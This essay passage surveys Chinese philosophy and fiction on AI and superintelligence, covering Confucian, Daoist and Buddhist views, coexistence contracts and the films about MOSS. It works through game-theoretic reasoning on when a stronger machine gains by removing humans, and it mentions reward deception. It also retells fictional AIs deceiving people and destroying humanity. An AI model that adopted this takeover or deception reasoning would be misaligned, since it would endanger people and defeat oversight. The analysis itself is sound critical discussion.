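Confucian scholars are also the most alarmed group in Song's account, because AI and robots threaten family relations and the care of the old. Filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents, is the foundation of Confucian ethics. Confucius complained that people in his day took it to mean feeding their parents, which he said was no different from feeding their dogs and horses if they did it without respect. A care robot can feed and lift an old man, but on this view it cannot fulfil his son's duty to him. But a couple who are both only children may have four parents to look after, and a robot that did the lifting could leave them more time to visit.

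Confucians study to become fully human, and pupils learn to restrain their desires through the pleasures and frustrations of a relationship with a teacher. Di Toro reports that Gan Chunsong, of Peking University, worries that education loses this social function when people entrust it to AI. Gan also thinks that biotechnology threatens the blood ties on which the Chinese family rests.

Gan also fears superintelligence, though these harms do not require it. He writes that nobody can predict what goals conscious robots would set themselves, or how they would use their physical and mental superiority to protect their interests. If people cannot avoid creating such robots, he wants the machines to have emotions, above all affection for family. The proposal is touching but possibly risky, since a machine with strong family feeling might regard other machines as its relatives.

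### Daoist immortals and Daoist distrust

Gai Fei, the most enthusiastic contributor, writes from the standpoint of Daoist religion, in which believers seek immortality. She suggests that a superintelligence might join the immortals as a "digital celestial" and help people transcend their limits sooner. She doubts it is worth trying to give such a being human values, because people know so little about how consciousness arises.

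Song makes this point more cautiously, saying that people have always lived with beings more capable than themselves in some ways. But people who believed in powerful spirits did not assume that all of them were friendly, and Daoist priests have many talismans and rituals for driving out demons. The immortals of Daoist legend are also mostly humans who earned their powers through long self-cultivation, while a superintelligence could have similar powers without going through that discipline.

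Older Daoist philosophy is much less favourable to clever devices. The *Laozi*, a collection of sayings attributed to Daoism's founder, warns that the more sharp tools people have, the darker the state becomes, and that clever techniques make strange things happen more often. In the *Zhuangzi*, another Daoist classic, a gardener refuses a labour-saving device because he fears it will make his heart mechanical. The ideal in these books is *ziran* (自然), being "self-so" or natural, reached through *wuwei* (无为), acting without forcing things.

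Robin Wang (2021), in *Can a Machine Flow Like Dao?*, applies this philosophy to present technology. She thinks machines cannot grasp *ziran* or flow like the *dao*, because that depends on a spirit that can live in the human body. Di Toro quotes her hope that AI could still learn from Daoism to adapt to the unexpected. She judges any technology by whether it brings people closer to the *dao*, and AI that alienated people from the natural world, or annihilated them, would fail that test.

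Paul D'Ambrosio, an American philosopher who works in Shanghai, applies the *Laozi* to alignment in *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises* (2025). He retells a story from the economist Joshua Gans, who gave his daughter a sweet each time she helped her little brother use the toilet. She began making the boy drink more water to earn more sweets. A system far cleverer than a child would find far better loopholes, and D'Ambrosio thinks that adding rules to close them repeats the mistake of treating ethics as a calculation.

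D'Ambrosio sees more promise in a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell's machine aims only to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns about them by watching what people do. D'Ambrosio would like it to stay uncertain. An example with invented numbers shows how permanent doubt could help. Suppose a machine's plan is equally likely to benefit its user by 10 or harm them by 6. If the machine goes ahead without asking, the average result is 2. If it lets the user veto a harmful plan, the result is 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 5. The machine therefore has a reason to accept correction, which it would lose if it became certain that the plan was good. The benefit depends on the user recognising a bad plan, which may be impossible when the machine is much cleverer.

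*Wuwei* is harder to apply to superintelligence. In the *Laozi*, the sage does not interfere and the people put themselves in order. That advice depends on people naturally tending towards harmony. A machine gets its dispositions from its training, so leaving it alone would let it act on them, whatever they were. D'Ambrosio has the more modest aim of getting people to adopt AI less hastily and to think about where they do not want it.

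### Buddhist doubts about machine consciousness

Liu Fenghe, the English volume's Buddhist contributor, denies that machines can ever have consciousness of their own. He argues that everything in the universe is a manifestation of Being, which neither begins nor ends, and that only Being can produce consciousness. In his view, human consciousness is one of Being's passing manifestations and cannot produce another, so AI remains an extension of human abilities. Liu would rather people sought enlightenment than discussed which values to put into machines. He says that ignorance and self-seeking cause the world's problems, and that any remedy other than enlightenment is as futile as drawing water with a bamboo basket.

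His argument seems insufficient. On his account, parents do not manufacture their child's consciousness either, yet Being manifests itself in the child. He would need a further reason why Being could not manifest itself in a machine.

Kai-wen Cheng (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Reconsidering Intelligence* through *prajñā*, the Buddhist term for insight into ultimate reality. Cheng argues that AI imitates human cognition, and that even a system that reproduced the Buddha's words would still be an object if it only followed programmed instructions. This is plausible about wisdom, but a machine could be dangerous without wisdom, just as it could without consciousness. Buddhist teachers themselves warn that clever people can be deeply unwise, and they consider such people capable of harm.

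The Buddhists in these books offer two kinds of calm, one from accepting that all things pass and the other from not believing in machine minds. Acceptance also has limits in Buddhism, since its followers aim to relieve suffering and take a precept against killing. Knowing that everyone will die someday does not excuse them from trying to prevent harm.

### What modesty about humans does not prove

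Giving up the belief in human supremacy changes how people see themselves but does not change the machine. Buddhist teaching is a reminder of this, since it counts rebirth as an animal as a misfortune, partly because of what stronger beings do to animals. People who expected to end up like the gorillas in Bostrom's comparison would get little comfort from having expected it if it happened.

Non-anthropocentrism can even support restraint. Song concedes that AI is not a "natural" development, so people who want to see humans live in unity with nature have reason to be suspicious of it. She reports that many Chinese philosophers want respect for natural ways of life to guide AI and sometimes suppress it. She also says human-centred thinking is still common in a rapidly industrialising China, so it is doubtful how far the old texts explain public attitudes today.

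Openness to change can also support either optimism or caution. People consulted the *Book of Changes* to avoid misfortune, and many of its judgements warn of it. Wilhelm's line about there always being a way out assumes that people survive to take it.

A simpler explanation for the calm is that many Chinese philosophers, according to the publisher's description of the English volume, are not convinced that machine intelligence will exceed that of humans. Calm based on that doubt does not show that they would remain calm if such a machine were built. Robin Wang and Liu Fenghe doubt that machines will have minds like ours. Among the contributors who take superior or conscious machines seriously, Gan and Zhao are frightened, Li is composed and Gai is delighted. All four draw on Chinese traditions, so the traditions alone do not determine how someone who expects such a machine will feel about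 it.

Song's third idea proposes harmony and compassion as values for an age of powerful technology. She hopes that humans who practise them will become good role models for AI. People could influence AI this way because language models learn from what people write. But the models learn from cruel passages as well as kind ones, and a system can learn to describe compassion without acting on it. Compassion, as Song describes it, also means that the stronger party should care for the weaker, so if machines became stronger than people, people would depend on the machines' compassion.

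### Cook Ding and the smart knife

Other philosophers use the traditions to decide which machines people should build. In *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development*, Wang Qian and Zhang Wei (2026) of Dalian University of Technology start from the principle that AI ought not to do everything it could do. They adopt an old maxim, 以道驭术, or “using the *dao* to guide technique”.

Wang and Zhang's main example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi* who carves an ox so skilfully that the work gives him joy and is good for his health. They imagine a smart knife that sees every joint and cuts better than Ding. It would be expensive to buy and repair, and keeping it in constant use would mean trucking oxen to one central slaughterhouse and trucking the meat out. It would also take away work that is good for Ding. The knife is better if you consider only the butcher, the blade and the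 ox, which Wang and Zhang call the small *dao*. The great *dao* includes society, nature, morality and the worker's own body and mind.

If smart knives became cheap, as computers did, the complaints about cost would disappear, and the only remaining objection would be that the work is valuable to Ding. That is a strong reason to protect satisfying work, but a weaker reason to protect jobs that are dirty or dangerous. Wang and Zhang accept that machines should take over work that damages people's health, but they object to a society in which nobody works at all.

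Wang and Zhang apply the same reasoning to companion robots, which they say should not reduce children's contact with adults or let grown children neglect their parents. They want engineers and ethicists to assess each line of AI research together and decide which to continue and which to halt before developers go ahead. They also suggest that something is probably wrong if a new application brings its maker obvious profit while users gain little and must keep handing over personal data and waiving liability.

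Wang and Zhang write that people who fear AI will rule humans are "deifying" it, because AI simulates only some functions of the brain's left half and the slow reasoning that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 2. They attribute intuition and creativity to the *xin*, which they connect with the right half and with Kahneman's fast System 1. They cite Hon Hsiao-Wuen, the Microsoft executive from the 2016 Boao panel, for the view that computers make the best left brain. But many AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, have made the opposite comparison, likening deep learning to fast intuition and treating slow reasoning as the part still to be built. The way AlphaGo picked out promising moves, for example, was closer to a player's intuition than to a logical proof.

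Wang and Zhang describe another way of losing control. If people surround themselves with automatic systems and give up work altogether, they may lose the basic abilities they need to run their society. If those systems then damage justice or the environment, people might be unable to reverse the harm, even though no machine has rebelled. The decline would be hard to notice because each step would save someone trouble, and by the time the effects were obvious, it would often be too late to undo them.

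## Proposals for sharing the world with superior machines

Wang Qian and Zhang Wei hope that people will choose not to build some machines. Other Chinese thinkers expect someone to build them anyway, and ask on what terms people could live alongside minds better than their own. These thinkers base their arguments more on self-interest, either the machines' or humans', than on the classics.

### A society of several kinds of mind

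Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, two philosophers at Xiamen University, set out a fairly detailed proposal in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* (2023). They argue that AGI is impossible in principle but that superintelligence is still coming.

Wang and Ma reach this odd position through a thought experiment. A virus threatens to wipe out humanity but cannot harm dogs, so surgeons move human brains into dogs' bodies. The resulting creatures would upset people's ideas about the difference between humans and dogs. Wang and Ma conclude that this difference was never a necessary one, and that the same holds for the difference between humans and a machine that thinks and acts like them. They argue that if nobody can say where human intelligence ends and AGI begins, nobody can achieve AGI. Superintelligence avoids this problem because it would be obviously different from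 us, just as people can recognise a bald man without knowing how many hairs make the difference.

The comparison with baldness works against them. Men go bald even though the border is vague, and most engineers would count a machine that nobody could distinguish from a human mind as a success. In the usual sense of AGI, any superintelligence would also be one. But their plan for coexistence doesn't need this claim. It runs as follows:

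1. Superintelligence will arrive, and it could threaten people's freedom and survival.
2. Future society can take only two forms. In a "homo-intelligence society" (单智慧体社会) there is one kind of advanced mind, and each new kind destroys and replaces the old. In a "hetero-intelligence society" (多智慧体社会) several kinds live together.
3. The first form is a zero-sum game, in which one side gains only what the other loses, and people would have no advantage in such a game against a superintelligence.
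4. The second is a positive-sum game, in which everyone can gain by treating others well.
5. People should therefore drop the demand that AI only ever obey them, and start working towards the second form now.

Wang and Ma list nine kinds of mind that might share this society, not counting unmodified humans. They include genetically enhanced people, cyborgs, swarms of machines, beings that exist only in virtual worlds, and a superintelligent planet.

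The second premise leaves out a lot. Chickens have survived the rise of humans, a more intelligent species, and greatly outnumber them at more than twenty billion, but few people would call their relationship with humans harmonious. Several kinds of machine could also form a flourishing hetero-intelligence society with no humans in it.

Wang and Ma want people to accept machines as moral subjects, using an argument borrowed from the philosopher John Searle. In his account of institutions, people create social facts by declaring that X counts as Y in context C, as when a piece of paper counts as money in a shop. Wang and Ma think humans have moral standing because they are self-aware and can declare that they have it, and that a self-aware machine could do the same. But in Searle's account, a declaration works only if other people accept it. A shopper can't pay with banknotes that only she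 has declared valid. A machine would therefore need humans to accept its moral standing. Once it was stronger than us, we would also need it to accept ours, and the theory doesn't explain why it would.

They propose several safeguards, including legislation, an independent review board modelled on medical ethics committees, and a global body for the ethics of technology. They also want policy to move gradually from containing AI (围堵) to channelling it (疏导). Chinese readers will probably think of Yu the Great, who in legend tamed a flood by digging channels after his father had failed with dams. Yu could do this because he knew which way water runs, and channelling a superintelligence would require similar knowledge of its aims.

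Compassion is the most important safeguard. Wang and Ma want developers to cultivate it in AI as early as possible, and think this would probably prevent human extinction or enslavement. The gorillas in Bostrom's comparison offer a hopeful precedent. The number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga volcanoes of central Africa has more than doubled since the early 1980s because people chose to protect them, though the gorillas could not compel this protection and have no control over where the park boundary runs.

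### A game that one player can end

Wang and Ma appeal to game theory without setting out a game, so the numbers here are only an illustration. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or betray. If both cooperate, each receives 3. If both betray, each receives 1. If only one betrays, the betrayer receives 5 and the other player receives nothing. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two selfish players who play once will therefore end up with 1 each.

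Repetition can change this. Let each player value the next round at δ times the present one, where δ is below 1. A low δ means that the player is impatient or expects the game to stop soon. Suppose both follow a strategy of permanent retaliation, cooperating until the other player betrays and then betraying for ever. The two options are worth:

Cooperate always: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Betray now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

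Cooperation is at least as good as betrayal when δ is 0.5 or more. At 0.5 both are worth 6, and at 0.8 cooperation is worth 15 and betrayal 9. Selfish players can therefore keep the peace without compassion if they care enough about the future. This is the strongest argument for expecting reciprocity to hold a mixed society together.

Now suppose that one player, the machine, can remove the other for good. It receives 5 in the round when it betrays and some amount v in every later round, when it has the world to itself. Nobody is left to retaliate. Ending the game is worth:

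5 + vδ/(1 − δ)

If v is 3, the same as the machine received from cooperating, it gains exactly 2 more by ending the game than by continuing to cooperate, whatever the value of δ. A more patient machine is therefore no safer for the humans, and if v is more than 3, a patient machine gains even more by removing them. Cooperation can last only if v is less than 3 and the machine weights the future at 2/(5 − v) or more, which is about 0.67 when v is 2.

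So a selfish machine would keep the peace only if it did better with people than without them. Economists have a reason to think it might, because two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. The better party benefits from concentrating on what it does best. But the weaker party may not earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from over 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because feeding them cost more than their work was worth.

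Evolution, the other theory Wang and Ma invoke, does offer examples of lasting partnership between unequal organisms. The mitochondria that power animal cells descend from free-living bacteria that began living inside larger cells more than a billion years ago. The partnership has lasted because neither side can live without the other. A superintelligence would depend on people in a similar way while they ran the power stations and chip factories it needed, but it would have an obvious reason to automate those facilities. Few people would choose the mitochondrion's position anyway, since it has lost most of its genes and can no longer live outside the cell.

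While a machine is too weak to end the game, it faces the ordinary version and does best to cooperate, whatever it would do later. People would therefore learn little from years of harmony about how it would behave once it could manage without them. Those who understood this might be tempted to strike first, which is the confrontation Wang and Ma want to avoid.

Compassion would lower v, because a machine that cared about people would gain little from a world without them. But giving a machine that compassion and making sure it lasts is the alignment problem, so Wang and Ma's plan still depends on solving it. Giving up the demand for obedience too early would also remove a way to correct mistakes.

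### The civilisation contract

The Scottish philosopher David Hume considered a similar case in 1751. He imagined rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make anyone suffer for mistreating them. He thought common humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not apply, because one side would command and the other would obey. Anyone who hopes for a binding agreement with a superintelligence has to explain what would deter the machine from breaking it.

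The writer Zhang Xiaoyu proposes a "civilisation contract" (文明契约) between humans and superintelligence. He argues that a superintelligence need not fear people, but may expect something to surpass it one day as it surpassed humans. It would then want its successor to respect the weak, so it has a reason to set a precedent by honouring an agreement with humans.

The idea is ingenious because the weaker party doesn't have to enforce anything. Suppose the machine loses 1 unit by sparing humans and would lose 100 if a successor destroyed it. Suppose also that it has a 50 per cent chance of being surpassed, and that keeping the contract raises the chance of its successor sparing it by 10 percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100, or 5 units, which is more than the 1 unit it loses, so the machine should keep the contract. These numbers are invented, but they show that if the machine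 loses little by sparing people, even modest doubts about its future could protect them.

The machine would have some reason for those doubts. It would know that at least one dominant mind, the human mind, had been overtaken. If several companies or countries were building such systems, it might also expect a rival to overtake it soon.

The 10 percentage points are harder to justify. Once a successor is in charge, it gains nothing by rewarding its predecessor for past kindness unless it expects to be surpassed in turn and thinks the next machine will take notice. The contract can therefore last only if no generation is ever sure that it is the last. A generation that was sure, perhaps because it had reached the physical limits of computing or controlled every chip factory, could break the contract safely. The generation before, foreseeing this, would have no reason to keep it either, and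 the same reasoning would apply to every earlier generation, back to the first superintelligence and to us.

If a superintelligence knew how to pass its own goals on to a new system, it could also build loyal successors and would not need their mercy. If it did not know how, it could refuse to build successors and try to stop others from building them. The contract therefore suits a machine that is able to overpower us but unable to align its successor or prevent one from being built.

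Scholars disagree about whether one system could shut out all rivals and become what Bostrom calls a "singleton". The Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa cites the computer scientist Yorick Wilks, who dismisses the idea as anthropological science fiction. Han thinks that artificial agents would need one another if they resembled people, because people produce knowledge collectively. That would make a society of machines more likely and give each machine some reason to keep its promises, though the machines could keep their promises to one another and still exclude people.

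Human history also poses a difficulty. People have driven many weaker species to extinction without worrying that something stronger would hold it against them. A superintelligence that studied this history would find little evidence that people already honor the contract. Zeng Yi's question about how people treat other forms of life is at least a reason to start honoring it.

Yang Qingfeng also favors a contract, and proposed contractual ethics as a response to superintelligence at a forum in April 2025, according to Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025). Yang and colleagues have since pointed to a weakness in ordinary agreements. Nations formed alliances because resources were scarce and survival was uncertain, but a state could withdraw once it became strong enough. They call this kind of agreement a negative contract and propose a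 positive one, in which people and machines would move from one-way alignment to "co-contracting".

Yang and colleagues describe the problem well, but calling the new contract positive doesn't give the stronger party a reason to stay in it. Blockchain engineers use smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically once its conditions are met. These bind people because people can't easily alter the code, but a superintelligence might find a way. Yang and colleagues want to go beyond such programs, but their Ethicist AI leaves the final decision to people, so the arrangement is more like employment than partnership, with an AI employee much stronger than its human employer.

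An agreement also requires some confidence that the other side means what it says. At the Fudan forum, Yan Hongxiu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University listed four ways alignment goes wrong, including one the university's account calls reward deception. A system that could deceive its trainers could presumably also deceive people negotiating with it.

### People who redesign themselves

Han Shuifa would rather narrow the gap between people and machines than negotiate across it, by having people direct their own evolution.

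He defends change by imagining the first anatomically modern humans holding today's debate. Some object that cooked food will alter people's bodies and enlarge their brains, and that unusually clever individuals will pull ahead of the rest. Others say that huts will destroy their culture and that clothing is an insult to the human form. If these objectors had won, nobody today would have the civilisation that opponents of enhancement want to protect. The story is a fair reply to people who think any change in human nature must be a loss, but early humans never had to keep up with their own inventions, as people would with superior machines.

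The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to genetic selection because he thought children whose parents had chosen their traits could no longer see their lives as their own work. Han answers that human dignity has developed over time, so freezing human nature at its present stage belittles people's capacity to develop. He writes that artificial agents, if they appear, will compete with us and so spur human evolution, as he believes tools have always done unnoticed.

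Han also argues that if people stopped developing, AI would stay at its present level and threaten nobody, since people make it. This is true only while people do the work of improving AI. A system that designs its own successor, as in Good's intelligence explosion, can advance even if its makers don't. Even before such a system exists, a few thousand engineers can build something that outpaces everyone else.

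Han mainly has in mind an interface between the brain and a computer. A chip could supply memories, and a person could gain the ability to calculate without training. Factories could make some intellectual abilities to order and upgrade them. In a hypothetical case, a person's brain and the attached machine begin with equal ability, and the machine's ability doubles every two years. After twenty years, the machine would be 1,024 times as capable as the brain. The brain would contribute about 0.1 per cent of the total, so the combination would keep pace with other machines almost entirely because of the attached machine.

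An interface also creates a new way to lose control. Han warns that someone could build a back door into it, or insert harmful programs, and so control a person's brain directly. A hostile machine could use the same access, even though people would be installing the device to keep up with superior machines.

Han acknowledges that enhancement would disrupt personal identity. He thinks people know they are the same person over time only through their memories. If people could store and exchange memories, one body could have several identities in turn, and several bodies could share one identity. He accepts that the present grounds for believing in free will would then fail, along with the legal and moral rules that depend on them. For example, if a thief swapped memories with someone else, it would be hard to say who should go to prison.

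These admissions strengthen the objection that enhanced humans would no longer be the humans anyone set out to save. Whether the objection holds depends on what people want to save. Enhancement might preserve the human line of descent, since gradual change does not break a lineage, but it would save people now alive only if their memories and characters survived the process. People who decline enhancement or cannot afford it would be worse off than before, because they would face superior enhanced humans as well as superior machines.

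Han takes this inequality seriously, but he points out that it began with the first tools and people did not give up tools because of it. He therefore wants the same enhancements made available to everyone rather than banned. That is sensible for a medicine that people take once. Equal access would be harder to maintain with implants that needed upgrading every few years, since anyone who missed an upgrade would fall behind again.

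Hu Yong, who teaches journalism at the same university, is much more suspicious. In *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化* ("Transhumans, posthumans and the possible alienation of humanity"), Hu (2023) distinguishes two movements that people often confuse. Transhumanists want to extend human powers without limit. Posthumanists, as he describes them, deny that humans have a special place and would judge a mind by how it works, regardless of its body. He draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who feared that people able to remake themselves and their whole surroundings would become objects of their own technology, which she called a loss in the stature of man.

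Arendt accepted that scientists could do such things, but asked whether people wanted them to. She considered this a political question too important to leave to scientists or professional politicians. Hu adds that it is an ethical question. He suspects that a wealthy elite is presenting its commercial interests as technical progress. But he accepts some kinds of self-transformation. Following the Brazilian philosopher Roberto Unger, he thinks people can become more "godlike" by widening their experience and freeing themselves from the past, as long as they do not try to become eternal or all-knowing.

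The two philosophies differ on whether people have a choice. Han writes that if human nature cannot change, it is heading for elimination. If he is right, people could survive only one outcome of a public vote on enhancement. Hu could reply that they should first vote on whether to build machines that would compete with them. The best support for this reply comes from Han, who notes that people have so far always decided the direction of AI and calls this their firmest basis for meeting its challenges. If they still have that power, they could use it to limit the machines as well as to alter themselves.

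At the Fudan forum, Pan Tianqun of Nanjing University introduced the "Ω-agent", a superintelligence that could surpass people within the noosphere, a realm of collective thought described by the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He suggested that such agents might one day spread beyond the Earth and merge with the cosmos. It is unclear from Fudan University's brief account what would become of individual people.

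Liu Yongmou, a philosopher at Renmin University in Beijing, told the same audience that research on superintelligence was a "dangerous fantasy". He wants AI to develop only within limits, in applications that people can control. Relying on AGI to solve existing problems, he said, was "like extinguishing fire with gunpowder". His objection could also apply to the brain interface, since its users would rely on the AI in their heads to protect them from other AI.

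## Thinking machines in Chinese stories and films

Chinese novelists and film-makers have depicted most of the arrangements that the philosophers propose, including obedient machines, copied minds and people engineered to be kind. Many of these stories end badly, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that Western stories are about robots that revolt, while Chinese tradition imagines machines as partners.

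Much of the research on this subject comes from a Cambridge project on how different countries picture intelligent machines. The project led to *Imagining AI*, a collection edited by Cave and Dihal (2023), with chapters by Bing Song and by two historians of Chinese technology. The project and the Berggruen Institute also held two workshops on Chinese stories in 2020.

### The king and the gardener

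The best-known early Chinese robot appears in the *Liezi*, a Daoist book. The craftsman Yanshi presents King Mu of Zhou with a figure that walks, sings when someone touches its chin and dances when someone touches its hand. The king watches with his concubines, and when the figure winks at them at the end of the show, he is furious and wants to execute Yanshi. Yanshi takes the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. The king tries removing its organs and finds that it cannot speak without its heart, see without its liver or walk without its kidneys. Delighted, he asks whether human skill can equal the Creator's, and takes the figure home.

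The king fears a rival for his women. He calms down when he learns that there is no man inside, although the figure did wink and no one in the story asks why. Much like Zhai and Peng, he reasons that a thing without a mind is no threat. The World of Chinese (2025) observes that Chinese writers of the past marvelled at what such machines did but explained how they worked only vaguely or not at all.

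The tale may not be entirely Chinese. Tradition dates the *Liezi* to the fourth century BC, but many scholars think it was compiled around AD 300. A Buddhist collection translated into Chinese in 285 contains a very similar story, in which a wooden man winks at a queen. The scholar Ji Xianlin argued that the *Liezi* borrowed the story.

The gardener in the *Zhuangzi* fears what he would become by using a machine. Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, sees an old man carrying water up from a well in a jar, and tells him about the well-sweep, a bucket on a weighted pole that can water a hundred plots in a day. The old man is angry at first, then laughs and says he knows about the device but would be ashamed to use it. His teacher taught him that people who have machines end up with machine business, which gives them a 机心 (*jixin*), a "machine heart", that schemes and cannot rest. Better control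 would not remove this danger, because the well-sweep already does what its user wants.

Even the *Zhuangzi* leaves room for doubt about the old man. When Zigong reports the conversation, Confucius replies that the man knows one thing but not the other, and looks after what is inside him while neglecting what is outside.

According to the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives*, the historian Zhang Baichun told the first workshop that thinkers of several ancient schools distrusted machines, but that people still invented them in one dynasty after another. His account adds to the doubt about how far old texts explain Chinese attitudes to AI today.

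Gai Fei, who elsewhere imagines a superintelligence joining the Daoist immortals, told the same workshop that spirits in Chinese stories are often friendly and deal with people on fairly equal terms. The organisers concluded that Chinese tradition seems to depart from the Western picture of machines as slaves. But Yanshi's figure is a possession, which the king carries off in a carriage, and the demons that Daoist priests drive out are not partners to humans either. In "Painted Skin", a tale by the Qing dynasty writer Pu Songling, a demon puts on the painted skin of a beautiful woman, moves in with a scholar and tears out his heart.

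### Servants that obey too well

Robots in Chinese science fiction before the late 1970s were mostly educational and obedient, according to Wu Yan, who studies the genre at a university in Shenzhen. Later generations, he told a workshop, began to worry about machines that disguise their intentions or rebel (Berggruen Institute, *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*). Publishing probably had as much to do with the early robots' good behaviour as philosophy did. The socialist state classed science fiction as children's literature, which made it more optimistic and ideologically correct (Song 2015, *After 1989*).

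In Wei Yahua's 1981 story 温柔之乡的梦 ("Dream of the Land of Tenderness"), a man marries a robot that never refuses an order. While drunk, he tells her to burn his research papers, and she does. His complete control over her ruins him because she lacks the judgement to resist a stupid command.

Wang Jinkang, an engineer who became one of China's leading science-fiction writers, wrote about the opposite danger in 生命之歌 ("Song of Life", 1995). A scientist gives a robot child the will to survive, then fears that robots with this drive will replace people, and stops the child's mind from growing. This is close to the third premise of the argument for loss of control. But in Wang's story robots have the drive only if someone gives it to them, so people could stay safe by leaving it out, which would not work under the premise.

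### A republic that lasted two hours

Liu Cixin, the author of *The Three-Body Problem*, was a young computer engineer when he wrote his first novel, *China 2185*, in 1989. The novel has circulated online but has never appeared as a printed book. The introduction to *A translation of the prologue from „China 2185“ by Liu Cixin* (2019) describes its China as a country with far too many old people. According to Song, an engineer enters Mao Zedong's mausoleum one night, scans Mao's brain cells and brings his mind back as software. Five other dead men return the same way.

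An uprising in cyberspace follows, started by an ordinary old man rather than Mao. He copies himself millions of times, and the copies found a republic that lasts for two hours, or 850 years of their time. They live about 3.7 million times as fast as the living, while Vinge gave his imaginary prisoner a speed advantage of a million. If the government spent ten minutes discussing the copies, about 70 years would pass in the republic.

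The government still wins. Its leader, a young woman, shuts down the whole internet, which also destroys the republic. Mao's ghost then talks calmly with her and says that immortality is only another kind of death.

Humans therefore end up in control, but only because every rebel lives on a network that humans can switch off and are willing to lose. By Vinge's reasoning, minds with centuries to prepare should have foreseen the shutdown and moved elsewhere. Liu's ending may still be plausible, because the rebels are human minds running fast, and many copies of one old man might share his blind spots.

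### The village that became good

Of these works, Wang's novel *Ant Life* (蚁生, 2007) explores most deeply whether people could engineer a mind to be kind, though it has no thinking machine in it. It takes place during the Cultural Revolution, when the state sent millions of young people from the cities to live in the countryside. One of them, Yan Zhe, extracts the substance that makes ants altruistic. He secretly sprays it on local villains, then on his fellow students, then on the whole village. Within days, everyone works willingly for one another.

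On Song's account, the experiment fails in two ways. The villagers are altruistic only towards their own community and ruthlessly kill members of other ant-like groups. They also need a ruler, because they can no longer think for themselves, and only Yan Zhe has kept a clear head. He recognises that nobody can reliably keep producing rulers who are always good and selfless, yet he takes on the role himself. Eventually he abandons the village and disappears.

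Wang was thinking of Mao, but both failures matter for plans to give machines compassion. A machine could be devoted to its owners, or to other machines like itself, and merciless to everyone else. Even if its makers succeed in choosing its values, someone has to be fit to choose them, and Wang's characters never find such a person.

### An insurance program in Mumbai

*AI 2041* (2021) alternates ten stories by the novelist Chen Qiufan with essays by Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who described China's AlphaGo fever. In the first story, "The Golden Elephant", a family in Mumbai joins an insurance scheme that uses their data and lowers the premium when they behave well. The father smokes less as a result. Then the teenage daughter, Nayana, grows fond of a classmate, and the premium rises. The program has learned to treat a relationship with a boy of his background as a risk, although nobody gave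 it any information about caste. Nayana decides to see him anyway.

The program reproduces an old injustice by doing what the insurer asked, not by overpowering anyone. Nayana still makes the final decision, but a poorer family might not have been able to afford her choice.

Chen expects people to give up more such decisions. In October 2026 he told the Russian site Life.ru that calculators had weakened mental arithmetic and satellite navigation had weakened memory for routes. He said writing would be the next skill to go, and decision-making might follow. Every tool, he said, amputates something while extending something else. The gardener would agree, but Chen does not think the trade is always bad, because it depends on whether people fill the time they gain with thought or with noise.

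### MOSS

The most famous thinking machine in Chinese fiction is MOSS, a computer in the film *The Wandering Earth* (2019), which Frant Gwo adapted from a novella by Liu Cixin. The sun is about to destroy the Earth, so people build giant engines and push the planet towards another star. On the way, Jupiter's gravity pulls it off course. MOSS, which runs the space station accompanying the Earth, calculates that the planet is lost and prepares to leave with a store of human embryos. An astronaut sets fire to MOSS's control room and flies the station into Jupiter's burning atmosphere, which helps blow the Earth clear.

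MOSS and the astronaut could agree on every probability and still disagree about the rescue, because they have different goals. The station carries about 300,000 embryos, and some 3.5 billion people are still alive on Earth. If the rescue had a 1 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), it would save 35 million people on average, more than a hundred times the number of embryos, but there would be a 99 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible should attempt the rescue, while someone who wants above all to keep the species going should leave with the embryos. Cognitive Business News instead describes the scene as a machine that calculates against a man who sees hope. The novelist Fei Dao used the film at the second workshop to ask which values people should teach to AI.

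*The Wandering Earth II* (2023) is set in the years before the voyage and makes the computer far more sinister. Governments have banned research on digital life, but Tu Hengyu, a programmer, secretly loads a copy of his dead daughter into a powerful new machine, the 550W, whose name reads "MOSS" upside down. Later the Moon starts falling towards the Earth, and older astronauts volunteer to die setting off the bombs that break it up. In a scene during the credits, MOSS tells a digital copy of Tu that it helped cause the disasters and that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humanity.

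The film, a blockbuster made for Chinese New Year, illustrates Bostrom's worry about mismatched goals. Its characters have saved the Earth, but they still depend on a computer whose goals they wrongly believe match their own.

### Liu Cixin's forecasts

Liu has become less reassuring about real machines as they have improved. In May 2023 he said ChatGPT would affect human society but would not lead to AI ruling people as it does in fiction, Qu reported in the South China Morning Post. By 2024 he thought AI might approach or surpass human intelligence in the long run, according to Global Times.

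Liu went further in a discussion at a science-fiction convention in Beijing on 28 March 2026, transcribed in *现实的引力与想象的边界* (2026) ("The gravity of reality and the boundaries of imagination"). He said people would first give AI dull and unimportant work, then more important decisions, and finally most of the running of society. He called this a road of no return. If people asked for their power back, AI might return it, but by then people might not want it or know how to use it. This could happen without a rebellion, like the decline Wang Qian and Zhang Wei describe, so a machine that obeyed every shutdown order would not prevent it.

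Another panellist, the investor Mi Lei, hoped that humans and machines would evolve together. Liu replied that people might be consoling themselves with this idea. He compared AI to an express train that will pass us in an instant and keep pulling away, leaving us no time to climb aboard. He said that adding a little human intelligence to something so far ahead might make no difference.

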